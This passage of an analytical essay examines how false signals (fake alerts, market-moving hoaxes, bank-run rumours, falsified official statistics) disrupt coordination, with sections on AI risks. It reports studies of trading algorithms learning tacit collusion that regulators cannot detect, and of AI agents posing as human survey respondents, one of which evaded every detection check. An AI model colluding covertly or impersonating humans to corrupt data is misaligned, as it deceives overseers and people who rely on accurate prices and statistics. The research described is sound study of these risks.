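Fewer people may have believed all this than the viral posts suggest. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, warned Watford against treating such posts as a sign that public beliefs had shifted. He said most such theories die "on the vine" as the news moves on. Watford documents calls to stockpile, but gives no sales figures or reports of empty shelves to show that people acted on them. The predicted blackout did not happen on 17 November, which gave believers an obvious reason to drop the theory.

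Still, a rumour like this can do harm even if few people believe it. A shopper who thinks the blackout is nonsense may buy extra water if she expects other shoppers to empty the shelves. Her decision depends on how many people she thinks believe the rumour, and a video with millions of views makes that number look large. An official who says on national television that nobody needs to stockpile corrects the rumour, but may also suggest to her that many people are stockpiling. This is speculation about November 2026, but it is a reason to measure purchases as well as beliefs when the next such rumour spreads.

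### Mistakes from inside

Many proposals for protecting alerts involve authentication, which lets a phone or broadcaster confirm that a message comes from an official source. Authentication would not have stopped the false Hawaii alert, which the emergency agency itself sent. AI could make this kind of mistake more common by helping officials write convincing warnings about things they don't fully understand.

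In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama apparently used a chatbot to make a graphic and published it, although it was inaccurate. It showed where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might threaten the coast. Laura Myers, who runs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, heard about it from a meteorologist and told the journalist Jake Bittle (Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*). Myers said that the manager wanted local people to focus on the danger to their county. The chatbot gave him what he asked for, "but it was not meteorologically accurate". The account is second-hand, and Bittle doesn't report that anyone was harmed because of the graphic.

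Most emergency agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts think its use is probably already widespread in state and local offices. Hundreds of companies are selling AI tools to these offices. The tools are useful because emergency managers often write in jargon and leave out information the public needs, and a chatbot can turn a draft into plain English in seconds.

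Using a chatbot to rewrite a warning is much safer than using it to generate the warning's contents. An official who asks a chatbot to simplify a forecast can compare the result with the original, but one who asks it to draw a wind map has nothing to compare it with unless a meteorologist has already made one. Hawaii's agency now requires two people to approve every alert. Under the same rule, the second person would catch a false wind map only if they knew enough about the weather to see the error.

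## Can false reports disable prices and banks?

A forger who wants to stop trains over a bridge only has to alarm one railway company. To move share prices, the forger has to fool many traders, and anyone who isn't fooled can make money by betting against them. Those bets have usually reversed the effects of false reports on stock markets quickly. Banks are more exposed, because a depositor who recognises a rumour as false gains little by ignoring it and may lose a lot if other depositors withdraw their money.

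### How a price coordinates strangers

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek used tin to explain how prices coordinate people who share no other information. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A canning firm on another continent sees only the higher price and uses less tin, while other firms produce more of the substitutes. Nobody gives an order, and hardly anyone needs to know why tin became scarcer. Hayek called prices "a system of telecommunications" and compared producers to an engineer watching a few dials.

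Acting on a price requires fewer assumptions about other people than following an evacuation order does. The canning firm doesn't have to trust an official or guess what other canners believe, because using less tin saves it money whatever they do. A price is also harder to fake than a text alert, since somebody has to pay it. A forger usually has to move the price indirectly, by changing what traders think something is worth.

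The harm from a wrong price depends heavily on how long the price lasts. Suppose the firm could switch to aluminium cans for $1 million, which pays off only if tin stays expensive for a year. A false report that doubles the price of tin for ten minutes won't make it switch. If the false price lasted two years, the firm would waste the $1 million, and miners would dig for tin that nobody needed. If false reports constantly moved prices, firms might learn to wait before reacting, and would then respond late to real shortages.

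### Three false reports

Three well-known false reports moved American share prices for a matter of minutes.

| | Hacked Associated Press tweet | Pentagon image | Tariff headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 23 April 2013 | 22 May 2023 | 7 April 2025 |
| False claim | Explosions at the White House had injured President Obama | There had been an explosion near the Pentagon | President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs |
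| Change in share prices | Down about 1% | Down about 0.3% | Up nearly 6% |
| Time taken | A couple of minutes | A few minutes | 10 minutes |
| Recovery | About as fast as the fall | Quick, once officials denied it | Within 23 minutes |

In 2013, someone took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report at 1:07 p.m. It was retweeted about 4,000 times in less than a minute, according to *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014). Share prices fell, wiping an estimated $136.5 billion off the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets*. The news agency and the White House denied the report, and most indexes ended the day higher. A security specialist told KQED that trading programs had reacted to alarming words such as "White House" and "bomb". That is plausible, but *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and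 the Hack Crash* notes that the speed of events and the secrecy of the algorithms make it hard to prove.

The Pentagon picture was possibly the first AI-generated image to move the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). The Russian state broadcaster RT and the financial site ZeroHedge shared it. Local police denied there had been an explosion, and a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat noticed that a fence in the picture merged into a crowd barrier. Snopes was cautious about blaming the picture for the fall in share prices. Shares often move by 0.3% for no obvious reason, and Fortune reported that investors were already nervous about a possible default by the US government.

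The tariff headline began with a real Fox News interview at about 8:30 a.m. The interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause in his new tariffs, and Hassett replied that the president would decide what he would decide. WBHM's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* traces the false version to an X account with just over 1,100 followers, which posted it at 10:11. An account with more than 850,000 followers repeated it about a minute after cheers broke out on the trading floor.

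Presenters on the business channel CNBC saw share prices jump and searched their screens for a reason. They found the headline and read it out at 10:15 while still looking for its source, according to a CNN report quoted in beSpacific's *How actual ‘fake news’ caused a market whiplash*. Reuters then published it, citing CNBC. The rise in prices therefore helped spread the rumour that was causing it. The S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, and lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41 after the White House denied the report, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. The Journal put the rise at nearly 6%.

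Some of that gain may have had other causes, since it began three minutes before the first known post and shares were already recovering from their early lows. The person behind the small account claimed to be passing on talk from trading desks, so the rumour may also have started earlier.

The one-line headline about a tariff pause had the largest effect, while the picture, probably made by AI, had the smallest. Tariffs affect the profits of companies all over the world, so investors stood to gain far more from a pause than they would have lost from smoke near the Pentagon. The headline was also believable, and two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries.

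### Why prices recovered, and what could stop them

Prices recovered partly because someone could check each claim within minutes. White House staff, for example, knew whether there had been an explosion there. Investors also believed the denials and could profit by acting on them. A trader who bought $10 million of shares after the 1% fall in 2013 could have made about $100,000 within an hour.

A denial doesn't always fully restore a price. On 8 September 2008, an article about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy resurfaced online, and traders mistook it for news. United's shares fell by as much as 76% within minutes, before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading. After the mistake came to light, they rebounded but closed 11.2% down. In *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise*, Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2011) used the wider stock market, an index of airline shares and the price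 of oil to estimate where the price would have been without the mistake. United's shares did not return to that level until the seventh day. Shares in four other big airlines fell by 26% to 32% at their lowest that day, and took about as long to recover.

Carvalho and colleagues could not explain the delay. They looked for evidence that thin trading, the financial crisis or investors' dislike of uncertainty had caused it, and found none. They think a week is probably too short to affect companies' investment decisions, so the episode hurt some United shareholders but did little to the price signal Hayek cared about.

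A false report could mislead people for longer if nobody could check it quickly, or if people didn't believe the official who denied it. Gabon's government, for example, could not have calmed a market with its video of President Bongo. Traders who recognise a false report also need enough money to bet against it, and may hold back if they expect the price to move further in the wrong direction before it corrects.

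AI could make matters worse if most investors relied on programs that all made the same mistake. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested AI systems that read the news and forecast events such as movements in share prices. After reading one invented article, the systems reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had disagreed with it. A real article in the same position changed forecasts only about a third as often, so the systems weren't just reacting to the latest article. They were also poor at telling real news from fake, and called nearly half of the genuine articles fabricated.

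Zhang and Stadie measured forecasts that nobody traded on. If many funds did trade on such forecasts, a false report could push a price further and keep it there longer. Checking the report with the company would also become more profitable. The danger is greatest for small companies and obscure events, where few people have a reason to check.

### A story that nobody had to believe

Even a public signal that makes no false claim can move a market. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research (2026), a small investment research firm, published an essay written as if in June 2028. In the story, AI has replaced so many office workers that unemployment is above 10% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. Citrini described the essay at the start as "a scenario, not a prediction".

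On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index fell 821 points, or 1.7%. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, blamed the tariffs and fears about AI competition, and did not mention the essay. But traders cited the essay as one reason for a 7% fall in American Express and a fall of nearly 6% in Mastercard, according to Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk*. In the essay, both companies lose business because AI shopping agents avoid card fees. Fortune (2026) reported that the Wall Street Journal counted the essay among the causes of the Dow's fall. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first AI sell-off partly caused by a work of fiction.

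The drop in the two card companies' shares is better evidence of the essay's influence than the drop in the whole market, which had several other possible causes. But fears about AI were already moving individual shares. IBM fell 13% that day after Anthropic described new programming features in Claude Code.

The essay contained no new facts, so it is puzzling that it had any effect. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners who were already uneasy about the Depression and the threat of war. Perhaps some investors found the essay's argument persuasive. But an investor who thought it was nonsense could also have sold American Express if she expected other readers to sell, hoping to buy the shares back at a lower price. Households in Morris and Shin's model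 rely heavily on the flood forecast for a similar reason. We can't tell from the price falls alone which kind of investor did most of the selling.

A denial is also less useful against a hypothetical story. The White House could deny considering a pause in tariffs, but nobody can check what unemployment will be in 2028. Critics had to dispute the essay's economics instead, as the trading firm Citadel Securities did that week, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

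The overall damage was small. By 24 February the S&P 500 was down less than 2% over the month, according to *People are getting fake news on their phones* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The article cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that American economic growth would be about half a percentage point lower if share prices fell by 10% and stayed there until the middle of 2026. A story would have to frighten investors for months to slow growth that much.

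### Do trading algorithms make prices less informative?

AI traders could also degrade prices by how they behave, without any false reports. Earlier automated trading mostly helped in normal times. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites research in which algorithms narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made quoted prices more informative. But high-frequency traders worsened the "flash crash" of May 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices, though they did not start it.

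The newer worry is that algorithms will learn to trade less on what they know. Suppose two traders learn that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each does best to buy about 3,300 shares, which pushes the price to about $106.70 and earns each of them about $11,100. If they agree to buy only 2,500 each, the price stops at $105 and each earns $12,500. The price then reflects only half of the news instead of two-thirds.

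Human traders would need to trust each other to keep to this, because either could make about $14,100 by secretly buying 3,750 shares. Aldridge reports that Dou and colleagues (2025) found that learning algorithms can collude in this way, which makes prices less informative. The algorithms in their simulations did so without communicating, so a regulator looking for a secret agreement would find none. Some learned to punish one another by trading aggressively for a while after the price moved further than it should have. Others shared a flaw in how they learned, giving up on bold trades after a few unlucky losses and never finding out that those trades paid well on average.

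The speed of such learning also matters. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two firms that used algorithms to set the prices of goods. The algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of simulations they learned punishments that made it unprofitable to undercut the other firm for one round. Completing 50,000 rounds takes about 14 hours if the firms change prices every second, but 137 years if they change them once a day.

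These are simulations of simple markets. In the share example, a third trader who learned the news could buy at $105 and push the price closer to $110, so collusion should be harder where many people have the same information. Collusion also makes a price slow to change, which harms coordination less than a price that moves at random. Canning firms would still all see the same price of tin, though they would save too little tin when a mine closed.

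### Why a sound bank can fail

In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained how a bank with good loans can still collapse. Suppose 100 people each deposit $100, and the bank lends out all $10,000. The loans will be worth 50% more in a year, but the bank only gets its money back if it calls them in early. The bank knows that 25 depositors will need their money early, but not which ones. It promises $110 to anyone who withdraws early and divides whatever is left at the end of the year among the other depositors.

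| Number who withdraw early | Each of them gets | Each person who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $110 | $145 |
| 50 | $110 | $135 |
| 72 | $110 | $111 |
| 80 | $110 | $90 |
| 90 | $110 | $15 |
| 100 | $100 on average | – |

If only the 25 withdraw, everyone else does better by waiting. But if more than 72 withdraw, waiting pays less than joining them. If all 100 try to withdraw, the bank runs out of money before it reaches the end of the queue. As with the resident and the driver, there are two stable outcomes, one in which the patient depositors all wait and one in which they all run.

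The loans are equally good in every row of the table. A false rumour can therefore destroy the bank even if nobody believes it, as long as enough people expect others to act on it. With these numbers, a depositor who doesn't need her money should withdraw it if she thinks there is more than about a 26% chance that everyone else will.

Real banks are often more fragile than this, because they lose money when they have to sell loans in a hurry. If the bank got only 80 cents for each dollar of loans it sold early, waiting would stop being worthwhile once 42 people withdrew. Since 25 of them would have withdrawn anyway, just 17 nervous people would be enough to make a run sensible for everyone.

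The process that corrected share prices doesn't work for bank runs. A trader who spots a false report can profit by buying cheap shares, but a depositor who spots one earns only her usual return by leaving her money in the bank. She can't easily check the bank's loans, and its denial is weak evidence because a failing bank would deny the rumour too. The truth may also come out too late, since a bank that has sold loans at a loss to repay depositors who withdrew their money may really be insolvent by then.

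Phones and online banking have made this more urgent. In 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in 24 hours, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. That was about a quarter of its deposits. At that average pace, depositors would have withdrawn about $1.1 billion before a correction as slow as the one in Hawaii arrived. However, the bank had just announced a large loss on the sale of bonds, so depositors had a real reason to worry, and this was not a run on a sound bank over a false story.

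### Insurance and pauses

Deposit insurance removes the reason to run on a bank. If the government guarantees a depositor's money, she loses nothing by waiting, even if everyone else withdraws. She no longer has to trust the bank or predict what other depositors will do, but she does have to know that the guarantee exists and trust the government to honor it.

Governments usually cap this insurance, partly because depositors who can't lose money have no reason to avoid reckless banks. The American limit is $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above it. After the bank failed, the government guaranteed all of its deposits.

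A bank can also stop paying out. If the bank in the example does this after 25 withdrawals, the other depositors know there will be $145 for each of them at the end of the year, so they have no reason to join the queue. But this works well only if the bank knows how many people really need their money, because if 35 do, ten of them can't pay their rent.

Stock exchanges use a similar pause. Nasdaq's halt in United's shares gave people time to discover that the bankruptcy story was six years old. During a halt, a shareholder can check a report without worrying that everyone else will sell first. American exchanges also stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. None of the three false reports triggered that rule, and it couldn't have stopped the 2025 surge because it applies only to falls.

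The drawback of pausing trading is that the market can't produce new prices. Aldridge cites evidence from Taiwan, whose stock exchange used to collect orders and match them at short intervals. When it switched to continuous trading in 2020, prices became more efficient for small and medium-sized companies. A 15-minute halt once in several years is a much smaller interruption, and it seems justified if it gives people time to check reports.

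### Could £10 of adverts start a bank run?

In a British study published in February 2025, two firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper Communications, estimated that every £10 a forger spent on social media adverts could move as much as £1 million of deposits. The firms used AI to create false headlines, websites and posts suggesting that customers' money wasn't safe, and showed examples to 500 people in Britain. Tech Monitor reported that 33.6% then said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely. About 80% said they were likely to share the material, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025).

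The firms then projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money. Counting everyone who answered "extremely likely" and a quarter of those who answered "somewhat likely" gives about the same number. The firms multiplied 405 by an average balance of £8,267 to get £3.3 million, or £10.7 million if people shared the adverts.

The projection assumes that people would do with their savings what they say they would do in a survey. Survey participants also read what the researchers show them, whereas most people scroll past adverts. For £10 to move £1 million, about 121 people with average balances would have to empty their accounts, and the forger would spend about 8p on each. British banks often pay new customers £150 or more to switch accounts, which suggests that people don't move their money that easily.

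The reported figures also include no baseline, so it is hard to know how many people would have said they were likely to move their money anyway. The firms had a commercial reason to find a serious threat, since banks that worry about disinformation may pay for help with it. Their report advised banks to monitor social media and hire disinformation specialists. The results could still be right, but an independent study would be more convincing.

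The survey does show that false stories about banks can alarm people, and AI makes such stories cheap to produce. In one of the firms' tests, AI generated 1,000 tweets in under a minute. The survey may also show that people forget about deposit insurance or don't trust it. At the time, the British scheme covered up to £85,000 per person at each bank, about ten times the average balance in the projection, so most people would have had nothing to gain by withdrawing their money.

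A better test would ask participants how many other customers they expected to withdraw their money, and would remind half the participants that their deposits were insured. OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classed the study as a report of a possible hazard because no AI-driven bank run had yet happened.

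## What happened where official statistics became false?

Official statistics are often hard to check because few organisations besides governments can visit thousands of shops or measure a whole country's harvest. Neither of the following cases involved AI. From 2007 to 2015, Argentina's government published inflation rates that were far too low, but most Argentines seem to have worked out roughly what inflation really was, and the deception mainly cost the country money. In 1958 and 1959, local officials in China reported harvests that were far too high. The state relied on these reports when deciding how much grain to take from the villages, and at least 16 million people died in the famine that followed.

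### How Argentina hid its inflation

Inflation in Argentina reached 12.3% in 2005, and the government pressed the national statistics office, INDEC, to bring the figure down. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) reports that officials wanted to know which shops INDEC surveyed. They also wanted INDEC to give less weight to items whose prices were rising quickly, and to use government-controlled prices even for goods the shops didn't have in stock.

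In February 2007 Argentina's government fired several senior staff at INDEC, the national statistics office, including Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index. The official monthly inflation rate fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February. INDEC's employees told the public what had happened and began monthly protests. The office stopped publishing some of its detailed figures and announced changes in method that it never explained.

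Other people soon began to measure prices themselves. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected them daily from supermarket websites. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) reports that his index rose by an average of 20.1% a year between 2007 and 2011, while the official one rose by 8.5%. Over four years, those rates would raise prices by 108% and 39% respectively. His method was probably sound, because it produced figures close to the official ones in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela (Cavallo, *Online and official price indexes*).

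Bevacqua produced an index too, using INDEC's old methods, and some provinces kept publishing their own. Inflation in these sources averaged about 10 percentage points above the official rate. The sources agreed closely for years, though they weren't completely independent, since Bevacqua's index may have included some of the online data in 2007.

In 2011 the government tried to silence private consultants by fining them 500,000 pesos each for refusing to reveal their methods. A judge rejected the fines, and the government then threatened the consultants with criminal prosecution. Opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, published a monthly average of the consultants' estimates instead.

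### How lenders, workers and households responded

Lenders quickly noticed that Argentina's official inflation figures were false. Some government bonds paid more when official inflation was higher, so understating inflation saved the government money at first. But most of those bonds belonged to the government's own pension funds. The bonds' price fell, and new borrowing became more expensive. In 2008 the government paid 15% interest on debt that it sold to Venezuela, although the global financial crisis probably explains part of that rate. Savers withdrew bank deposits and moved money abroad, and in 2011 the government restricted purchases of foreign currency.

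Unions and employers seem to have ignored the official rate too. In late 2012 wages were rising by about 30% a year while official inflation was about 10%. If both figures had been right, workers' purchasing power would have been growing by about 18% a year, which is hard to believe. Argentines couldn't sign contracts with payments that rose automatically with inflation, so they needed their own estimate whenever they negotiated pay or rent.

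The wage figure came from INDEC itself, as did the GDP deflator, a broader measure of prices that showed inflation of about 20%. The government couldn't lower that inflation figure to 10% without implying that the economy was growing by more than 15% a year.

Cavallo and colleagues used these contradictions in an online experiment with 3,138 adults in December 2012. Six groups read that inflation was 10%, 20% or 30%, according to either an official or an unofficial source, and a seventh group read no message. Each message matched a real indicator. Participants then estimated inflation over the previous year, and the table shows each group's average estimate.

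| Rate in the message | Estimate if the source was official | Estimate if the source was unofficial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

Participants who read nothing estimated 28.3%. An official figure of 10% had almost the same effect as an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% almost the same effect as an unofficial 30%. Participants therefore treated the official figure as about 10 points too low, which was roughly correct.

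The researchers' model predicts this. Suppose a woman thinks inflation is 24% and that the government understates it by 10 percentage points. She expects an official figure of 14%, but reads that it is 20%. She adds back the 10 points to get 30% and, if she gives that figure the same weight as her earlier belief, now thinks inflation is 27%. She may also conclude that the government understates inflation by a little less than she thought.

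The participants were much better educated than Argentines in general, and only 24% had voted for the president, compared with 54% nationally. The results were similar after the researchers adjusted for such differences. The researchers also warn that in similar experiments, only about half of people's response reflected real learning, while the rest came from effects such as repeating a number they had just seen. Still, people's expectations also moved quickly away from the official rate and towards the unofficial ones outside the experiment, in a household survey that began in 2006.

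The lie about inflation was steady, which helped because a constant error doesn't make a signal less precise. A union and an employer who both add 10 points to the official rate can still use it to agree on a wage. If the union adds 15 and the employer adds 5, they have to argue about inflation first. The experiment didn't ask participants what correction they thought other people were making, so it can't show how often such disagreements happened.

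The false statistics may also have made good news harder to believe. From September 2008 to July 2009, unofficial inflation fell by 13 points, but expected inflation fell by only 7. In the experiment, raising the unofficial figure from 20% to 30% changed estimates about twice as much as raising it from 10% to 20%. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that years of manipulation had taught people to suspect any low figure, even from a private source. This is a guess, because they have no experiment from before 2007 for comparison. If they are right, the manipulation also damaged trust in the private statistics that people used in place of the official ones.

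Restoring reliable statistics was slow. A new government took office in December 2015 and suspended the official index. Bevacqua, back at INDEC, said it would take eight months to produce a new one. The government fired her again in February 2016.

### From false harvests to famine in China

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly industrialise China and collectivise its farms. Officials who urged caution risked their careers, while enthusiasts won promotion. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how local officials competed to report record harvests. In June a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes a hectare. By September officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice a hectare, or 45 kilograms per square metre.

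All 22 Chinese provinces with figures for 1958 reported more grain than they had grown. Jilin overstated its harvest by 13%, Sichuan by 100% and Shandong by 308%. A province that reported its true harvest would have looked like a failure beside its neighbours, so each official had more reason to exaggerate if the others did.

Leaders in Beijing knew the reports were too high. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, gave Mao an estimate of 425 million tonnes after allowing for exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million. Statisticians later put the harvest at 200 million. Like the participants in Argentina, Tan corrected for a bias, but he had no independent figure he could use to estimate its size.

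A change in how the state bought grain made the exaggerated reports more harmful. From 1955 to 1957, the state set each area's sales according to a normal harvest. From 1958 it used an estimate of the coming harvest, so it demanded more grain when the estimate was exaggerated. Leaders worried about having too much grain, and Mao proposed planting less. The area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Millions of farm workers had already moved to jobs in industry.

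The 1959 harvest was 15% smaller than the previous one, but the state took at least 10% more grain. It had normally taken nearly 30% of the harvest. A village that used to grow 100 tonnes and hand over 30 would now grow 85 and hand over 33, so the grain it kept would fall by about a quarter, from 70 tonnes to 52. The state sold some grain back to villages that were short of food, but China also exported a net 4.16 million tonnes in 1959, enough to feed about 20 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each.

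Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4 million people in 1959, 10 million in 1960 and 2 million in 1961. They compared death rates with the average for 1955 to 1957, so errors in the records would change the totals. The earlier estimates they cite range from 16 million to 30 million. The historian Frank Dikötter, who wrote *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, has put the toll at 45 million or more.

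### How much did the false reports explain?

Researchers disagree about whether Beijing was deceived. Fan and colleagues think it largely was, based on how officials moved grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to villages. In 1959 the provinces with the worst famine were already selling more back, so their officials must have known that people were hungry. But Beijing didn't start taking less grain from those provinces until 1961.

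This argument's weakness is that it assumes leaders who knew about the famine would have tried to relieve it. Dikötter writes that Mao received many reports of the horror and pushed for more grain anyway. At a meeting in March 1959, Mao ordered the party to take up to a third of all available grain. *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Zhou, 2016) also concludes from Chinese archives that the campaign's failure quickly became evident and that officials deliberately ignored it. If Dikötter and Zhou are right, the same grain records show that leaders were indifferent to the famine.

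The decision to plant less is good evidence that leaders misjudged the 1958 harvest, since they would hardly have cut planting if they had expected a shortage. But Mao proposed the cut in 1958, so it is weak evidence of what he knew in 1960. Fan and colleagues mention a few reports of shortages that reached Beijing in 1959. Leaders told local officials to solve the problem, and months later the officials falsely reported that they had.

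In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, Meng, Qian and Yared calculate that China produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive. The regions that produced the most food per person also had the highest death rates. They argue that a planned economy could produce this result even if no one lied, as long as the government couldn't easily collect new information and respond to it.

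Suppose the state expects one region to grow 200 units of grain per person and another to grow 120, and sets quotas of 100 and 20 so that each keeps 100. If both harvests then fall by 15%, the first region grows 170 and keeps 70, while the second grows 102 and keeps 82. The more productive region has less to eat, even though every report was honest.

Fan and colleagues reply that the system wasn't always so rigid. After floods in 1954, for example, the state cut its purchases in Hubei province from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent grain in. Provinces with poor harvests generally sold less to the state in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. That suggests something specific went wrong in those two years, but it could have been false information or Mao's determination to press on.

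Officials' careers also mattered. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with those run by alternate members, who ranked lower and had more to gain from promotion. Alternate members took more grain, and the death rate in their provinces was about 1.1 per thousand people higher. Kung and Chen found that rank alone could explain about 17% of the excess death rate. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014) tested the idea again by comparing officials on either side of the cut-off for full membership.

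That 17% doesn't measure the harm from false reports, because an ambitious official could exaggerate the harvest but could also take too much grain while knowing exactly how little there was. None of these studies estimates the share of deaths that accurate reports would have prevented. Most likely, false reports did much to cause the excessive demands of 1958 and 1959, while rigid quotas and leaders who punished bad news kept the famine going.

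### Why the harm was so different

Both governments tried to stop people from correcting the figures, but Argentina's had less power to do it. A judge overruled it, consultants could safely publish their estimates through Congress, and a university in the United States hosted research on the online index. Anyone could also compare the official rate with the prices at a supermarket.

China had closed its private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal the shortage. Newspapers reported miraculous harvests, and local officials staged tours for visiting leaders. The national statistics bureau depended on local bureaus for its figures. Its head, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them, so some provinces may have had correct figures that they did not report. When the defence minister,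 Peng Dehuai, criticised the false reports in 1959, Mao purged him, which showed other officials that honesty could be punished.

Mao eventually had to look for his own substitutes for the official statistics. In late 1960 he asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Early the next year Liu Shaoqi, the second most senior leader, went back to his home region and learned how exaggerated the harvest figures had been. China's grain imports then rose from 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961, and deaths fell sharply.

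Mistakes based on the false figures were also easier to correct in Argentina than in China. An Argentine worker who accepted too small a pay rise could ask for more the next year. A Chinese village handed over its grain because of the report, and people had starved by the time anyone corrected the number. Substitute signals are most useful when people can check them before doing something they can't undo.

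The comparison is imperfect because Argentina was much richer than China, and a wrong inflation rate is less dangerous than a shortage of food. Argentina's government also knew that its figures were false, while China's may have been among those deceived. Two cases can't show how much of the difference came from substitute signals, but in both countries people's behaviour changed once they had a figure they could believe.

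### Can AI corrupt a survey?

Governments use surveys to measure unemployment, incomes and much else. An AI agent, a program that can carry out computer tasks by itself, can now fill in a survey while pretending to be a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that gave each imaginary respondent an age, an income and a home state, and answered consistently with those details. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents.

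Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents, depending on the poll, would have been enough to change who was leading in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 people. The number is small mainly because the race was close. A one-point lead in a poll of that size is 16 people, so 17 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it.

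Those results show what an agent can do, but not how many are already answering surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested for them on seven online platforms. They first tried 12 checks on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught many agents but few humans. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On the platforms, the share who did ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk, an Amazon service that has since closed to new customers. Some of those who failed were probably people who had looked up answers or pasted in text.

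The five checks caught every agent that ran on its own with an improved version of Westwood's instructions. They also caught all six agents built by outside experts who didn't know which checks the survey used. The checks sometimes missed agents that had a person's help, and they caught one product in only two-thirds of attempts.

One expert who knew all the checks built an agent that escaped detection every time. It took 22.5 minutes to finish, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. That would deter someone who wanted the money but would hardly deter someone who wanted to change a result, since 52 such responses would cost about $320. The forger would still need to create accounts and get the pollster to select them.

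Some commercial AI agents refuse to complete surveys meant for people. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Google's Gemini agent refused to complete a survey in all 90 trials because the consent form asked for real human responses. Perplexity's agent completed the same survey in 7 of 30 attempts.

Real people can also have AI write their answers, which is harder to detect. In a pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, according to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. Copying or pasting doesn't prove that someone used AI, but the result suggests that AI-written answers may be a problem even on a platform with few automated respondents.

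### What this means for official figures

Many official surveys are better protected than online polls because the agency chooses addresses at random and contacts the people who live there, so a forger can't volunteer to take part. Westwood thinks such surveys are probably immune to fake respondents. However, someone the agency chooses can still ask a chatbot to fill in the form, and an agency that compensated for falling response rates by buying answers from an online panel would lose much of the protection.

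Johnson and Williams (2026), in *AI Threats to Official Statistics*, warn that AI-generated responses are a growing problem for American federal statistics, along with declining response rates and trust. But no statistical agency appears to have published a count of AI-generated answers in its surveys. The high failure rates on online platforms can't substitute for such a count, because agencies recruit respondents so differently.

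AI-generated survey answers could do more damage than ordinary mistakes because they may all be wrong in the same direction. NORC's *Fraud Problem Reshaping Survey Research* makes this point about fraudulent responses in general, which bias results instead of canceling out. Suppose that in a survey of expected inflation, humans answer 4% on average and AI agents answer 2%. If a fifth of the answers come from agents, the average is 3.6%. If that share doubles the next year, the average falls to 3.2%, although no human has changed their mind. A central bank might take the fall as a sign that its policy was working. Argentines could correct for a bias that stayed at about 10 points, but nobody can correct for one that changes with an unknown number of agents.

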